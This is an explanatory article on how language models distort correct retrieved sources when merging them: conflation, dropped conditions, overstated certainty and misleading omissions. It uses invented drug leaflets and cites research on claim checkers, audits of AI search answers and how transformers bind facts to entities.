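# Errors language models introduce when they merge several correct sources into one answer

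## How a language model turns several documents into one answer

A language model is a program that writes text one small piece at a time, choosing each piece by its probability given what came before. Many systems built on such models first collect documents, such as web pages, drug leaflets or reports of clinical trials, and the model then writes a single answer from them. A synthesis error is a distortion that appears in this answer even though the documents are correct and contain the information needed. For example, the model may give one drug's dose as another's, or present a tentative finding as firm.

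### From question to answer

Most of these systems use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which software finds documents for a question and a model writes its answer from them. Developers adopted RAG because a model's knowledge stops growing when its training ends. According to *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Agentic Era* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a model without retrieval cannot answer questions about things such as a client's files or yesterday's news.

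Before anyone asks a question, software splits the documents into passages of manageable size and stores them in an index. When a question arrives, the system may reword it or break it into parts, and a retriever then searches the index. Some retrievers match the words of the question. Others convert questions and passages into vectors, which are lists of numbers that represent meaning, and look for the passages whose vectors are closest to the question's. Many systems combine the two methods, since word matching misses paraphrases but is often more reliable for rare names and codes.

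Retrieval usually returns more passages than the model can use well. A selection step ranks them again more carefully, drops duplicates and may cut a passage down to its relevant sentences. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a pipeline that then bundles the chosen passages with their source, web address and date.

The documents and the question go into the prompt, the text that the model receives as input. *Do Multi-Document Summarization Models Synthesize?* (DeYoung, Martinez and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual form, in which the documents are joined into one long string, with special markers between them. Some designs process each passage separately before combining them, but Tang and colleagues call the shared prompt the default, because it works with any model that accepts a longer input. When two drug leaflets are joined this way, only the marker between them and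 their wording still link each dose to its drug.

Last comes the writing. Let x stand for the whole input and y₁, y₂, y₃ for the successive tokens (words or parts of words) of the answer. The model gives the answer the probability

p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | y₁, x) × p(y₃ | y₁, y₂, x) × …

and produces the tokens in that order. The formula contains no separate step that lists what each document supports and compares the entries, although a system can instruct the model to write out such a comparison first. DeYoung and colleagues criticize the standard training of summarization models as short-sighted for a related reason. Training raises the probability of the words in a reference summary, and no part of the objective measures whether the finished text reflects the documents taken together.

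Synthesis errors arise in this writing step. In *MSRS*, Phanse, Zhou and colleagues (2025) gave models exactly the right documents, bypassing search, and found that combining them was still difficult. Reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, did significantly better. Tang and colleagues don't give the step a separate section in their review because they consider it "a trivial language modeling process" once the evidence has entered the model. That description is a poor guide to accuracy, though it is defensible as a remark about system design, since the engineer has few choices left to make.

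Merging can also start earlier. Some of the systems that Tang and colleagues review compress the retrieved passages into summaries before adding them to the prompt, or summarize whole clusters of passages while building the index. In agentic RAG, the model decides whether to search again and when to stop, so material may accumulate over several rounds. A summary written midway can contain the same distortions as a final answer, and these carry over into the answer built from it.

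### Two invented leaflets

Suppose that a patient asks an assistant how to take drug A and drug B. Both drugs are invented, and so are their leaflets.

According to leaflet A, adults take 500 mg of drug A twice a day, or 250 mg twice a day if their eGFR is below 30. (The eGFR, or estimated glomerular filtration rate, is a measure of kidney function that doctors derive from a blood test.) According to leaflet B, adults take 50 mg of drug B once a day, and raise this to 100 mg once a day after two weeks if pain persists. Leaflet B adds that one small trial suggests the drug may ease sleep. Both leaflets are accurate, the retriever finds both, and the model writes:

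> Both drugs are taken twice a day, drug A at 500 mg and drug B at 100 mg. Drug B also improves sleep.

| In the answer | In the leaflets | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Drug B twice a day | Drug B once a day; drug A twice a day | Conflation: a true statement about one drug, attached to another |
| Drug A at 500 mg | 500 mg, but 250 mg if eGFR is below 30 | Dropped condition: the exception for weak kidneys is missing |
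| Drug B at 100 mg | 50 mg at first; 100 mg only after two weeks, if pain persists | Dropped condition: the starting dose and the waiting period are missing |
| Drug B improves sleep | One small trial suggests it may ease sleep | Raised certainty: the answer is more confident than its source |

A new user of drug B who follows this answer takes 200 mg a day, four times the leaflet's starting dose of 50 mg. The missing condition doubles the single dose to 100 mg, and the borrowed frequency doubles the daily total again. A patient with an eGFR of 25 takes 1,000 mg of drug A a day instead of the correct 500 mg. The sentence about sleep doesn't affect the dose of either drug, but it might persuade someone to choose drug B for a benefit that nobody has established.

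An adult with healthy kidneys would still take drug A correctly. Every figure in the answer appears in one of the leaflets, so a pharmacist who skimmed the answer for unfamiliar numbers would find none.

### Faithfulness, factuality and how to test for them

An answer is faithful if it agrees with its sources, even when they are wrong, and factual if it agrees with the world. People use "hallucination" for failures of both kinds, so *Context-Fidelity Boosting* (2026) distinguishes factuality hallucinations, which depart from verifiable facts, from faithfulness hallucinations, which contradict, ignore or add to the supplied text.

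*The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (Valjakka, Mylläri et al., 2026) turns the distinction into two formal tests. Both divide an answer into individual claims. The answer is unfaithful if any claim lacks support in the reference text. It is factually incorrect only if a claim contradicts the reference, or if a specific claim such as a date or a number is false. The tests give different results when an answer adds something true that the reference lacks. If drug A causes drowsiness but leaflet A omits this, an answer that mentions it is factually correct but unfaithful. Conversely, if a printer's error had turned 50 mg into 500 mg in leaflet B, an answer that copied the 500 mg would be faithful but factually incorrect.

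A text supports a claim, in this sense, if it entails the claim, meaning that the claim must be true whenever the text is true. Leaflet B entails that adults start drug B at 50 mg a day. It contradicts the claim that they take it twice a day. It neither entails nor contradicts the claim that drug B improves sleep, because a hint from one small trial doesn't settle the question. Software can estimate these relations. Valjakka and colleagues used a classifier to estimate the probability that the reference entails the answer, and counted the answer as a hallucination when the estimate fell below 0.5.

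A claim-level check splits an answer into short claims and tests each one against the sources. The merged answer contains five claims: a frequency and a dose for each drug, and the effect on sleep. Drug A's frequency passes, but Drug B's frequency and the effect on sleep fail. The two doses are harder to grade because the leaflets give 500 mg and 100 mg only for some patients. A strict checker rejects these doses but a lenient one accepts them, which is one reason an answer can pass the check and still be unsafe.

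The checker is often a model judge, a language model that grades another model's output according to written instructions. Belem, Maekawa and colleagues (2024) used one in *From Single to Multi*, a study of summaries of up to ten documents, to compare each point in a summary with points already annotated in the documents. The judge rated the match as full, partial or absent, then rated it again with the two texts swapped. The researchers kept the worse rating, so both added and missing details could lower the grade.

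A model judge's ratings depend on how its prompt defines an error. Valjakka and colleagues compared seven judges with human annotators who had labelled 900 answers for factual correctness. For most combinations of judge and answering model, the judge agreed with the humans more when prompted to assess factual correctness rather than support in the reference. A judge's score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which property it was prompted to assess. For merged answers, faithfulness to the sources is usually the property that matters.

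### Other failures that look the same

A wrong answer about the two drugs could also have other causes. The retriever might find leaflet A but miss leaflet B, or leaflet B might be wrong. The model might also fabricate, which means adding content that appears in no source, such as a claim that drug B is safe in pregnancy. These are not synthesis errors, because the model has not distorted correct and sufficient documents.

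In *Classifying and Addressing the Diversity of Errors in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems*, Leung, Belbahri and colleagues (2025) built a RAG system and sorted its errors by the step that caused them. In one retrieval failure, the question concerned the financing of two companies, but the top-ranked passages all related to only one of them. Another question asked for a patient's medical history, and the model supplied a history of Parkinson's disease that did not appear in its passages. Their scheme covers only errors that arise within the system, so it excludes false documents.

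Leung and colleagues' closest parallel to the merged leaflets involves two defendants, M. Ward and Q. Ruiz. The model was asked what sentence each had received. It correctly answered four years for Ward, but instead of giving Ruiz's five-year sentence, it wrote that Ruiz could appeal within 30 days. Leung and colleagues attribute this error to the model treating facts about two people as related and combining them wrongly.

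A reader cannot always tell from the answer alone which failure occurred. In another of their cases, the software had split a document just after the sentence that introduced a company's online booking platform, and the model replied that the documents did not specify the platform. If a similar split had removed the kidney exception from leaflet A, the model would have written the same "500 mg" without receiving the exception. A reader would have to inspect the passages in the prompt to distinguish this failure from a dropped condition.

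Tang and colleagues note a similar weakness in tests that score only the final answer, which cannot show whether the retriever missed the evidence or the model failed to use it. In an analysis of failures in *FAIR-RAG* (2025), a system that refines its searches over several rounds, 31.0% occurred after the correct evidence had reached the model, so better search would not have prevented them. That share includes faulty reasoning as well as faulty merging.

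### From news digests to AI search

Programs were writing single summaries of several documents before today's language models existed. Researchers call this task multi-document summarization, and in the 1990s they mostly applied it to news. *Generating Natural Language Summaries from Multiple On-Line Sources* (Radev and McKeown, 1998) describes SUMMONS, a program that wrote briefings on terrorist attacks. Other software first extracted facts such as the victims and the type of event into templates, and SUMMONS combined these into sentences. If two sources gave different casualty figures, it reported the contradiction and attributed each figure to its source. Columbia Newsblaster, online from late 2001, produced daily summaries of general news. Evans, Klavans and McKeown (2004), in *Columbia Newsblaster*, explain that it grouped articles by topic. Where the articles were very similar, it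 fused matching sentences. Elsewhere it copied whole sentences, which at least kept any exceptions they contained.

Later systems composed their summaries word by word, and researchers applied them to scientific papers and medical studies as well as news. DeYoung and colleagues use the word "synthesis" only for the harder part of this work, in which the inputs may conflict and the summary has to convey what they show on balance, as with film reviews or trials of a treatment. Phanse and colleagues use the term "retrieve-then-summarize" for the form of RAG that adds a search step before the summarizer. Deep-research assistants do something similar but return a detailed report instead of a short summary.

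Search engines have since brought merged answers to a mass public. Google's AI Overviews, the summaries shown with its search results, passed 2.5 billion monthly users in June 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Google's AI Overviews Exceed 2.5 Billion Monthly Search Users*. In *Q2 2026 earnings call*, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai (2026), put its conversational AI Mode above one billion. The pages behind such answers often disagree. *Conflicts in Texts* (Liu and Roth, 2025) cites research in which 25% of unambiguous factual questions typed into Google brought up conflicting evidence. An answer that states one position without mentioning the conflict contains an error, a hidden disagreement. The two leaflets cannot illustrate this error because they never contradict each other.

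## Why an answer can mislead when every sentence has a source

A claim-level check treats an answer as faithful if every claim in it passes. One weakness is that a cited source may not support the claim. In *Verified Misguidance*, Seo, Jeong and colleagues (2026) found that 30.6% of the citations they examined distorted their sources, although the models cited real, accessible pages. A careful checker could catch these distortions by reading the pages, but would have more trouble when the sources support every claim and the answer still leaves the reader with a false belief.

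The case for checking claims one at a time rests on four premises:

1. An answer says no more than the sum of its claims.
2. A checker can judge each claim alone.
3. Support survives when claims stand side by side.
4. What an answer leaves out does not change what it says.

If all four are true, sources that support each claim also support the whole answer. Developers have good reason to want to check answers one claim at a time, since a short claim is easy to compare with a passage and a failed claim shows where the error is. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026), which locates mistakes in deep-research assistants, still uses this approach, splitting their output into sentences and testing each one independently.

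### Order and connecting words

The way an answer joins its claims can add meaning that none of them has alone. *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies* (Chiang and Lee, 2024) gives a deliberately absurd example: because Mount Fuji is the highest mountain in Japan, the population of Tokyo is about 14 million. Both facts are true, but the first doesn't explain the second, and a program that extracts only the two facts leaves out this false causal link.

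The order of sentences can imply a cause even without a connecting word. Suppose an answer reads, "The patient started drug B. The patient developed a rash." Most readers will conclude that the drug caused the rash. If the medical record dates the rash to the week before the patient started the drug, that conclusion is wrong even though both sentences have support.

Zheng, Lapata and Pan (2025), in *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts*, built a benchmark called MontageLie to test whether checkers notice such reordering. They started from 1,303 summaries of books and television episodes. The language model GPT-4o-mini split each summary into events, a program shuffled them, and the model wrote a new story in the shuffled order. In one example, Mike is violent towards Amy, who then leaves him and goes out with John. The reordered version puts the outing first, so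 Amy seems to have provoked the violence.

The researchers set the difficulty by the share of event pairs that changed places. For n events, this is

number of reversed pairs ÷ [n(n − 1) / 2]

A story with ten events has 45 pairs of events. The easiest versions reverse the order of 36 to 40 pairs, and the hardest reverse only three to six.

Zheng and colleagues then measured how reliably each checker scored correct summaries above reordered ones, on a scale where guessing gives 50%. FActScore, a widely used checker that reports the share of an answer's claims that have support, reached 50.5% with GPT-4o-mini verifying the claims. The same model reached 64.2%, the best result for any existing checker, when it compared the whole summary with the whole source. A new method that also compares the order of events reached about 65%.

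GPT-4o-mini is a small model from 2024, and current models may well do better when they read the whole text. A stronger model would not fix FActScore, because splitting the text into separate claims removes the order of events before the model receives them. MontageLie's stories are deliberately deceptive, so the results show that checkers can miss scrambled events, but not how often models scramble events when they merge real documents.

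A claim-level check can cover implied claims, such as "the rash followed the drug", as well as stated ones. The list of claims then includes everything the answer conveys, but the checker has to read the answer as a whole first to find the implied ones.

### Names and pronouns

Whether a source supports a claim depends on what the claim refers to, which is often clear only from the neighboring sentences. "Take it once a day" is correct in the leaflet for drug B but false after a sentence about drug A, because "it" now refers to drug A. The meaning of "patients" can change in a way that is harder to notice. In a trial report it means the people who took part, perhaps adults over 65 with heart failure, but in an answer it seems to mean anyone with the disease.

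An answer can mislead even when it copies its sources word for word. In *Extractive is not Faithful*, Zhang, Wan and Bansal (2022) collected 1,600 summaries that 16 systems made by copying sentences, or parts of sentences, from 100 news articles. Annotators found at least one of five types of problem in 30.3% of the summaries. For example, one article reported that most climbers fail to reach the top of Everest but do leave their trash. The next sentence began "That's why" and described an Indian army team's plan to collect the waste. One summary kept "That's why" but omitted the mention of trash, so the team appeared to be going because climbers fail to reach the top.

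Most of the problems were milder than this. In 15.4% of the summaries, a word such as "he" or "that" had no clear referent, and in 3.9% it referred to the wrong thing. The systems were also older and could not rephrase what they copied. A current model can replace "that" with the right noun if it keeps track of what the noun was.

Even a full name may not identify one person. Chiang and Lee chose 500 names that several people on Wikipedia share. For each name, they gave models five retrieved passages and asked for a biography. Llama-2-13b-chat, an open model from 2023, wrote about a Dick Hanley who was born in 1936 and died in 1970. The birth year is that of a swimmer, and the death year is that of a namesake in American football. Wikipedia supports every claim in the biography, so the biography has a FActScore of 100% even though it merges two men into one.

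To measure the problem, annotators scored 100 biographies from each of three models in two ways. They first accepted a claim if any namesake's page supported it. They then required a single person's page to support all the claims that a reader would take to be about one person. ChatGPT's score fell from 98.3% to 92.1%, and that of a model called Tulu fell from 91.9% to 83.2%. Llama's score fell the most, from 94.8% to 78.4%, which put it below Tulu's. Llama was good at copying sentences from the passages, which helped its first score, but it was worse at keeping the namesakes apart.

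These are conflations in the strict sense, because the passages had titles, such as "Dick Hanley (Swimmer)", that showed which person each was about. Newer models probably make fewer of them, since ChatGPT already wrote a separate biography for each namesake in most cases.

The natural fix is to rewrite each claim to include its context. "He died in 1970" becomes "Dick Hanley, the swimmer born in 1936, died in 1970", which no page supports. This mostly works, because a checker can judge the rewritten claim on its own. But if the program that rewrites the claims consults the sources, it may produce "Dick Hanley of American football died in 1970", which is true and passes, although no reader of the biography would have understood the original sentence that way. Chiang and Lee avoid this in their automatic version by having the model group the claims using only the paragraph.

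### Rules with exceptions

Suppose that every claim now names its drug and its patient in full. Classical logic then seems to guarantee that supported claims can stand together safely. The guarantee is a property called monotony, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Non-monotonic Logic* states as follows. Let Γ be a set of premises, Γ′ any further set, and Cn(Γ) everything that follows from Γ. Then

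if φ ∈ Cn(Γ), then φ ∈ Cn(Γ ∪ Γ′)

A conclusion that follows from some premises still follows when more are added, because a new premise can only narrow the range of situations in which all the premises are true. It cannot add a situation in which they are true and the conclusion is false. For example, if leaflet A entails a claim about drug A and leaflet B entails a claim about drug B, the two leaflets together entail both claims.

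Dosing advice such as "Adults take 500 mg twice a day" is a default, a rule that applies unless something about the patient overrides it. Reasoning from defaults is defeasible, meaning that people draw the conclusion tentatively and may retract it when they learn more (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy).

Imagine that leaflet B had one more line, telling people who also take drug A to halve their dose of drug A. A model then writes:

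> Take drug A at 500 mg twice a day and drug B at 50 mg once a day.

Leaflet A supports the first half of the answer and leaflet B supports the second. But the answer gives a dose of 1,000 mg of drug A a day, and an adult with healthy kidneys who takes both drugs should take only 500 mg. Both leaflets are correct, and the extra line in leaflet B overrides the dose in leaflet A. A checker that stops at the first supporting passage will miss that line.

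A logician could object that monotonicity has not failed here, because leaflet A states its rule incompletely. The full rule says that an adult takes 500 mg twice a day if no exception applies, and no additional document can overturn that. But we cannot conclude that a particular patient should take this dose until we know that no exception applies, and leaflet A alone cannot establish that. Another leaflet may state an exception, or the patient's blood test may show that one applies. Readers assume that exceptions nobody has mentioned do not apply to them.

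The objection is correct, but it does not help the claim-level check. If "support" means strict entailment, leaflet A does not support the dose for any particular patient, and much ordinary advice would also fail the check. The claim has support in the everyday sense, but another passage can take that support away.

The practical remedy is to test each claim against all the passages at once, looking for text that overrides it as well as text that supports it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that people can retract a conclusion without new information, after looking more closely at what they already have. A model with both leaflets in its prompt likewise already has the text it needs to check.

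### What the answer leaves out

The remaining premise, that omissions do not change what an answer says, has been studied most in medicine. Wong, Ali and colleagues (2025) argue in *Retrieval-augmented systems can be dangerous medical communicators* that a search answer can match its sources line by line and still give patients a very different impression than the sources do. They tested Google's AI Overviews and Perplexity, an AI search engine, with 178 queries.

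Of the 178 queries, 39 concerned 13 diagnoses that are controversial in the medical literature. The researchers searched for each diagnosis by name, and then for its symptoms in two wordings. Searching for a condition's symptoms presupposes that the condition exists. The other 139 queries concerned 28 procedures, such as breast biopsy. Some were about why the procedure is safe or why it is dangerous, and others were about its complications. GPT-4o labelled the answers, and the researchers spot-checked its labels.

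| What the answer mentions | Google AI Overviews | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| The dispute, when the query is the diagnosis alone | 100% | 100% |
| The dispute, when the query asks for symptoms | 56% | 69% |
| How often complications occur | 4% | 5% |
| Benefits of the procedure, when the query asks for complications | 6% | 10% |

The searches by name show that both systems could find the dispute, but a change of wording removed it from many answers. Some of the loss probably occurred during search, because the "safe" and "dangerous" queries led to largely different pages. The average overlap was 0.16 for Google and 0.31 for Perplexity, where 1 would mean identical sets. Wong and colleagues also describe losses in the writing, including an answer about double mastectomy that left out a condition stated in its source. Their percentages are based on what the answers mention, not on what the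 retrieved pages contained, so it is impossible to tell from them how much of the loss came from each stage.

The systems date from 2024, and later work supports only part of these findings. In *Auditing Google's AI Overviews and Featured Snippets*, Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025) used 1,508 real queries about baby care and pregnancy. Only 11% of the AI Overviews contained medical safeguards. But when the researchers held the topic and type of question constant, they found no evidence that answers matched the positive or negative tone of the query. Tone is a coarse measure, because an answer can stay neutral while its selection of facts changes.

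Yun, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *This Treatment Works, Right?*, removed search from the comparison by giving eight models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, the same abstracts of clinical trials. They asked about each treatment in positive and negative wording, for example "Does X work for Y?" and "Does X not work for Y?" The two answers reached the same conclusion in 72.0% of pairs, compared with 76.2% when the researchers asked the positive question twice. Repeating a question unchanged therefore produced a different conclusion almost a quarter of the time. Changing the wording lowered agreement by only about four percentage points more, which shows that wording affects the writing step as well as the search. In conversations where the user kept pressing one view, that gap grew to nearly eight points.

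Two audits from 2026 offer more direct evidence on whether it is enough for each claim to have support. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026) checked 98,020 claims from that spring and found 89% consistent with the cited pages, and 94.8% for health topics. *Does the Citation Matter?* (Agnoli, Barna and colleagues, 2026) collected AI Overviews for about 3,500 health questions in September and graded them against criteria physicians wrote for each question. The answers earned 54.2% of the available points for accuracy and 21.6% for completeness. Missing content accounted for 89% of the lost accuracy points, and stated errors accounted for the rest.

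Agnoli and colleagues also found much weaker support for individual statements than Xu and colleagues did. They estimated that the cited pages supported 56.7% of the statements they could check, but the two rates are not comparable because their questions were longer and harder and they used a different checker. Within their own data, answers with better-supported statements scored no higher on accuracy and completeness (the correlation was 0.01), so the share of supported statements did not predict whether an answer contained what physicians thought a patient needed.

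The low completeness score does not mean that most of these answers mislead, because the criteria describe a thorough reply, and physicians wrote them for chatbots whose answers are somewhat longer than an AI Overview. A missing point may only have been a useful addition, or it may change the meaning of the rest of the answer.

### When an omission distorts

Every summary omits something, so omission alone cannot count as an error. *Reasoning About the Unsaid* (2025), a study of misinformation in news, describes a range from benign summarization to malicious manipulation. Wong and colleagues consider a stronger objection, that a system should return only what users ask for. Someone who searches for complications may already know the benefits, and unrequested caveats clutter the answer and can be patronizing. They reply that people tend to search for confirmation of what they already believe,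 and that researchers and clinicians have their own specialized tools. This reply justifies adding some context, but it does not establish which context an answer must keep.

Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *What's Left Unsaid?*, offer a starting point from news previews, which consist of a headline and a picture. They compare what a reader would understand from the preview with what the same reader would understand from the full article. A preview is misleading if the difference substantially shifts the perceived nature or implications of the event. The word "substantially" leaves a lot open. Defeasible reasoning suggests a sharper test for merged answers:

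An omission is a distortion if the omitted material was in the sources given to the model and would make a reader with this question withdraw a conclusion the answer states, implies or assumes.

Leaving out a fact that would only add a further conclusion makes an answer incomplete but doesn't distort it. For example, if an answer about how to take drug B doesn't mention that it may ease sleep, readers who later learn this don't have to revise anything they concluded from the answer. But if an answer to an unknown reader omits the kidney exception for drug A, a patient with an eGFR of 25 who later learns of it has to reject the dose they took from the answer as wrong for them.

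Tom's Guide's *'We work to make broad improvements'* describes a similar real case, reported by the Guardian early in 2026, in which a search for the normal range of liver blood tests produced an AI Overview full of numbers that did not account for the patient's age, sex or ethnicity. A reader would naturally use the range to judge whether a test result was normal. If the cited pages gave different ranges for men and women, some readers would have to withdraw that judgment. Google later removed the overview for that search, according to Gizmodo's *Google Pulls Some Health-Related AI Overviews as Industry Goes All-In on Healthcare*.

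The test requires a judgment about readers, which people can make consistently when the cases are clear. Three annotators matched the labels in Li and colleagues' benchmark with more than 94% accuracy. But the benchmark kept only previews on which two language models had agreed, which removed many doubtful cases. Two of Wong and colleagues' query types are harder to judge.

The first example is a patient who already believes in a disputed diagnosis and asks for its symptoms. The answer may list them exactly as the literature describes them. It neither states nor creates the false belief, but it takes for granted that the condition is established, so the test has to cover presuppositions as well as statements. If a retrieved page explains that many doctors doubt the diagnosis, leaving this out distorts the source. If none of the pages mentions the doubt, the reader is no better off, but the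 model has not distorted its sources and the failure is in retrieval.

A bare list of complications is harder to judge, because the test gives different results for the two missing items. Someone who asks about the complications of a biopsy doesn't conclude from the list that biopsies have no benefits, so omitting the benefits leaves the answer incomplete rather than misleading. The objection about users who already know the benefits is correct here. Omitting the rates is more serious, because a long list without numbers can suggest that complications are common. A reader who drew that conclusion would withdraw it on learning that complications are rare according to the source. Wong and colleagues' figures don't show whether patients do draw it, since they record only what the answers mentioned.

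## Facts attached to the wrong drug, dose or patient

An answer that leaves nothing out can also mislead by attaching a fact to the wrong drug, as when the model with the two leaflets gave drug A's frequency for drug B.

### What counts as conflation

Take a statement with a gap where its subject belongs, such as "adults take … twice a day", and write P(X) for the statement with X in the gap. An answer contains a conflation if

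- the sources support P(X),
- the answer asserts P(Y), where Y is something other than X, and
- the sources do not support P(Y).

The last condition excludes facts that X and Y share. If both leaflets recommended two doses a day, the model would have made no error.

In a fabrication, by contrast, the statement is not true of anything in the sources. *Diagnosing Dense Same-Class Attribute Misbinding in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) uses this difference to sort the errors of models that answer questions about pictures. If a model gives the wrong color for the clothes of one person in a group, the error counts as a misbinding when a neighbor is wearing that color and as a hallucination when nobody in the group is. By the same rule, an answer that gives the dose of drug B as 75 mg is a fabrication, because neither leaflet contains that dose.

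A misread number has the right subject but the wrong value, for example because the model added a zero. This error can look identical to attaching a number to the wrong drug. If an answer wrongly gives the dose of drug B as 500 mg, the model may have used the dose of drug A or turned 50 into 500. A researcher could check by changing the dose in leaflet A to 400 mg and repeating the question. If the wrong answer usually changes to 400 mg too, the model is taking it from leaflet A.

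Inference across a drug class is harder to distinguish from conflation because it is sometimes legitimate. A warning that all penicillins can cause allergic reactions applies to any particular penicillin. But a cure rate from a trial of one penicillin applies only to that drug. An answer about a related drug may mention the result if it names the drug in the trial.

Drug names encourage this kind of inference because many endings, such as "-cillin", officially indicate a class. In *What's in a Name?*, Mo, Yang and colleagues (2026) added real endings to meaningless stems and found that models often described the resulting drugs, such as "dimicillin", as real medicines. The researchers examined 70 such replies by hand and found that 79% contained facts traceable to real drugs. A small open model, OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, also confused two real drugs, describing the antihistamine antazoline as working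 like the decongestant naphazoline. The models had no documents to draw on, so these errors came from memory, not from combining sources.

### Kinds of conflation

X and Y can be two drugs, two groups of patients, two routes for the same drug, or the same patient at two times. The examples below are invented.

| What the model mixes up | In the sources | In the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Drug | 60% of patients improved on drug C; no trial of drug D | 60% of patients improved on drug D |
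| Population | Adults take 400 mg; children take 10 mg per kg of body weight | A child of 12 kg takes 400 mg |
| Route | 30 mg by mouth, or 10 mg by injection | 30 mg by injection |
| Unit | 5 ml of syrup, which contains 50 mg | 5 mg |
| Time | 40 mg a day at home; 20 mg a day after discharge from hospital | The discharged patient takes 40 mg a day |
| Study arm | Nausea in 12% of patients on the drug and 4% on placebo | Nausea in 4% of patients on the drug |

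The child should take 120 mg, so the answer more than triples the dose. The injection is also three times too strong, while the unit error leaves the patient with a tenth of the correct dose. The error about the study arm doesn't change a dose, but it makes the drug look much easier to tolerate than it is.

Conflating two populations resembles dropping a condition. If the adult dose is 400 mg, an answer that reads "Take 400 mg" omits the restriction to adults, while one that reads "Children take 400 mg" assigns the adult dose to children. A parent might give the same overdose after reading either answer, but a checker has to look for a missing restriction in the first and the wrong population in the second.

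A model that can act as well as write may carry out the mistake itself. *Entity Binding Failures in Tool-Augmented Agents* (2026) reports tests in which models used software to send emails, move meetings and delete documents. The models sometimes used the right tool on the wrong target, for example by emailing the wrong person named Alex, but they never chose the wrong tool.

### Evidence about the wrong drug

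The most direct measurements of conflation in medical answers concern the first row of the table. Caruzzo, Yoo and Kim (2026), in *Deceptive Grounding*, studied RAG answers that present clinical evidence about a different drug as evidence about the drug in the question. Such an answer can pass the usual automated checks, with no fabrications, near-perfect faithfulness and real citations, because every claim comes from a document.

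They tested 13 models on a factorial benchmark, which varies several features of the test cases in combination to separate their effects. Under the hardest conditions, the models made this error in 8% to 87% of cases, and those with additional medical or biomedical training reached 86.7%. Mo and colleagues saw a similar weakness in Meditron3-7B, a medically trained version of the general model Qwen2.5-7B. In open-ended questions, it treated nearly every name as a real drug, including complete nonsense words. Medical training may teach a model to produce clinical answers more effectively than it teaches the model to notice missing evidence, but this is a guess.

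The researchers designed the hardest conditions to provoke the error, so the 87% shows how badly a model can fail but is a poor guide to how often users encounter the problem. Caruzzo and colleagues instead examined a deployed RAG system on 740 pairs of a drug and a disease. The error rate was 7.8%, or about 58 pairs, and it rose to 13.6% for recently approved drugs. A new drug has fewer publications, so a search may return evidence about an older, related drug instead. The model's training data may also contain less about the new drug. Mo and colleagues found that OLMo relied somewhat more on the ending of a drug's name when the drug was rare in its training data, but the correlation was weak (about −0.2) and appeared in only one of their two tasks.

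The researchers also ran an ablation in which they removed the drug-specific clinical evidence from the documents. The conflations disappeared, but the models still gave unsupported answers. All the remaining failures were fabrications, in which the models invented evidence instead of misapplying evidence from the documents. Cleaning up the documents is therefore not enough. The model must also learn to say when it has no evidence. Fabrications are at least easier to catch, because no document supports them.

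If the documents contain evidence only about a substitute drug, retrieval has also failed. The model could still have answered faithfully, because the documents show which drug they concern. It could have said that they contain no evidence about the drug in question, or reported the evidence under the substitute's name.

To detect the error, Caruzzo and colleagues check whether the cited evidence applies to the drug in the question. Judged against human labels, this check had a precision of 97.0% (the share of flagged answers that contained the error) and a recall of 98.7% (the share of answers with the error that it flagged). Caruzzo and colleagues say that no existing evaluation framework includes such a check, although Chiang and Lee's stricter score for biographies relies on the same idea.

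Precision depends on how common the error is. If a check reached these two figures on a test set in which half the answers were wrong, it would wrongly flag about 3% of the correct answers. In a system where only 7.8% of answers contain the error, the same false alarm rate would reduce precision to about 73%, because a much larger share of the answers are correct. The check would still be useful for deciding which answers a person should review.

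The check also covers only one kind of conflation. An answer that states the adult dose of the right drug for a child still passes, because the evidence does concern that drug. To catch the other kinds, the checker would also have to compare the population, route, time and study arm.

A citation alone offers little protection against these errors. In *How Do LLMs Cite?*, van Dort and Heuss (2026) investigated what leads Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model, to add a citation. They gave it each question twice, once with a relevant document and once with an irrelevant one, and copied parts of its internal state from one run to the other. Whether the model added a citation depended heavily on whether the same name appeared in the document and the question. If other models use this shortcut, they might cite a document for a claim about drug D even when it mentions D only as a comparison,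 though the experiment did not test that case.

### How a transformer links a fact to its subject

A transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, represents each token as a vector and updates these vectors in a series of layers. In a step called attention, each token draws information from earlier tokens, taking more from those whose key vectors better match its own query vector.

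To answer from two leaflets, the model has to keep track of which dose belongs to which drug. Researchers who study the inner workings of models call this binding. Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, investigated it with short texts that place Alice in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand. They propose the following mechanism:

1. The model gives each pair an abstract tag, or binding ID, which does not depend on the names in the pair.
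2. It adds the tag for the first pair to the vectors for "Alice" and "France", and the tag for the second pair to those for "Bob" and "Thailand".
3. When a question mentions Bob, the model looks for the country with the same tag as Bob.
4. It finds Thailand and answers "Bangkok".

For an entity e and an attribute a in pair k, the two vectors are

entity vector = f(e) + b(k)

attribute vector = g(a) + c(k)

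where f(e) and g(a) represent the content, and b(k) and c(k) represent the tag. If this is correct, exchanging the tags of the two countries should exchange the answers, even though the text stays the same. Feng and Steinhardt did this in LLaMA-30B, an open model from 2023. Accuracy fell from at least 99% to at most 3%. When they exchanged the tags of the people as well, the pairs matched again and accuracy returned to at least 97%. Adding random vectors instead had almost no effect.

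These texts contained only two pairs. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, used lists of up to 20 groups and nine open models with 2 to 72 billion parameters. Suppose the text is "Pete loves jam, Ann loves pie" and the question is who loves pie. A model can use three signals to find Ann:

- The positional signal indicates that pie is in the second group, so the answer is the name in the second group.
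- The lexical signal leads from the word "pie" to the name linked with it.
- The reflexive signal points directly at "Ann", and the model sets it up earlier in its processing.

The positional signal was precise at the beginning and end of a list but blurred in the middle, where it spread to neighboring groups. The researchers described the combined effect with a formula that gives each group i a score:

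score(i) = w₁ · N(i; p, σ²) + w₂ · 1{i = l} + w₃ · 1{i = r}

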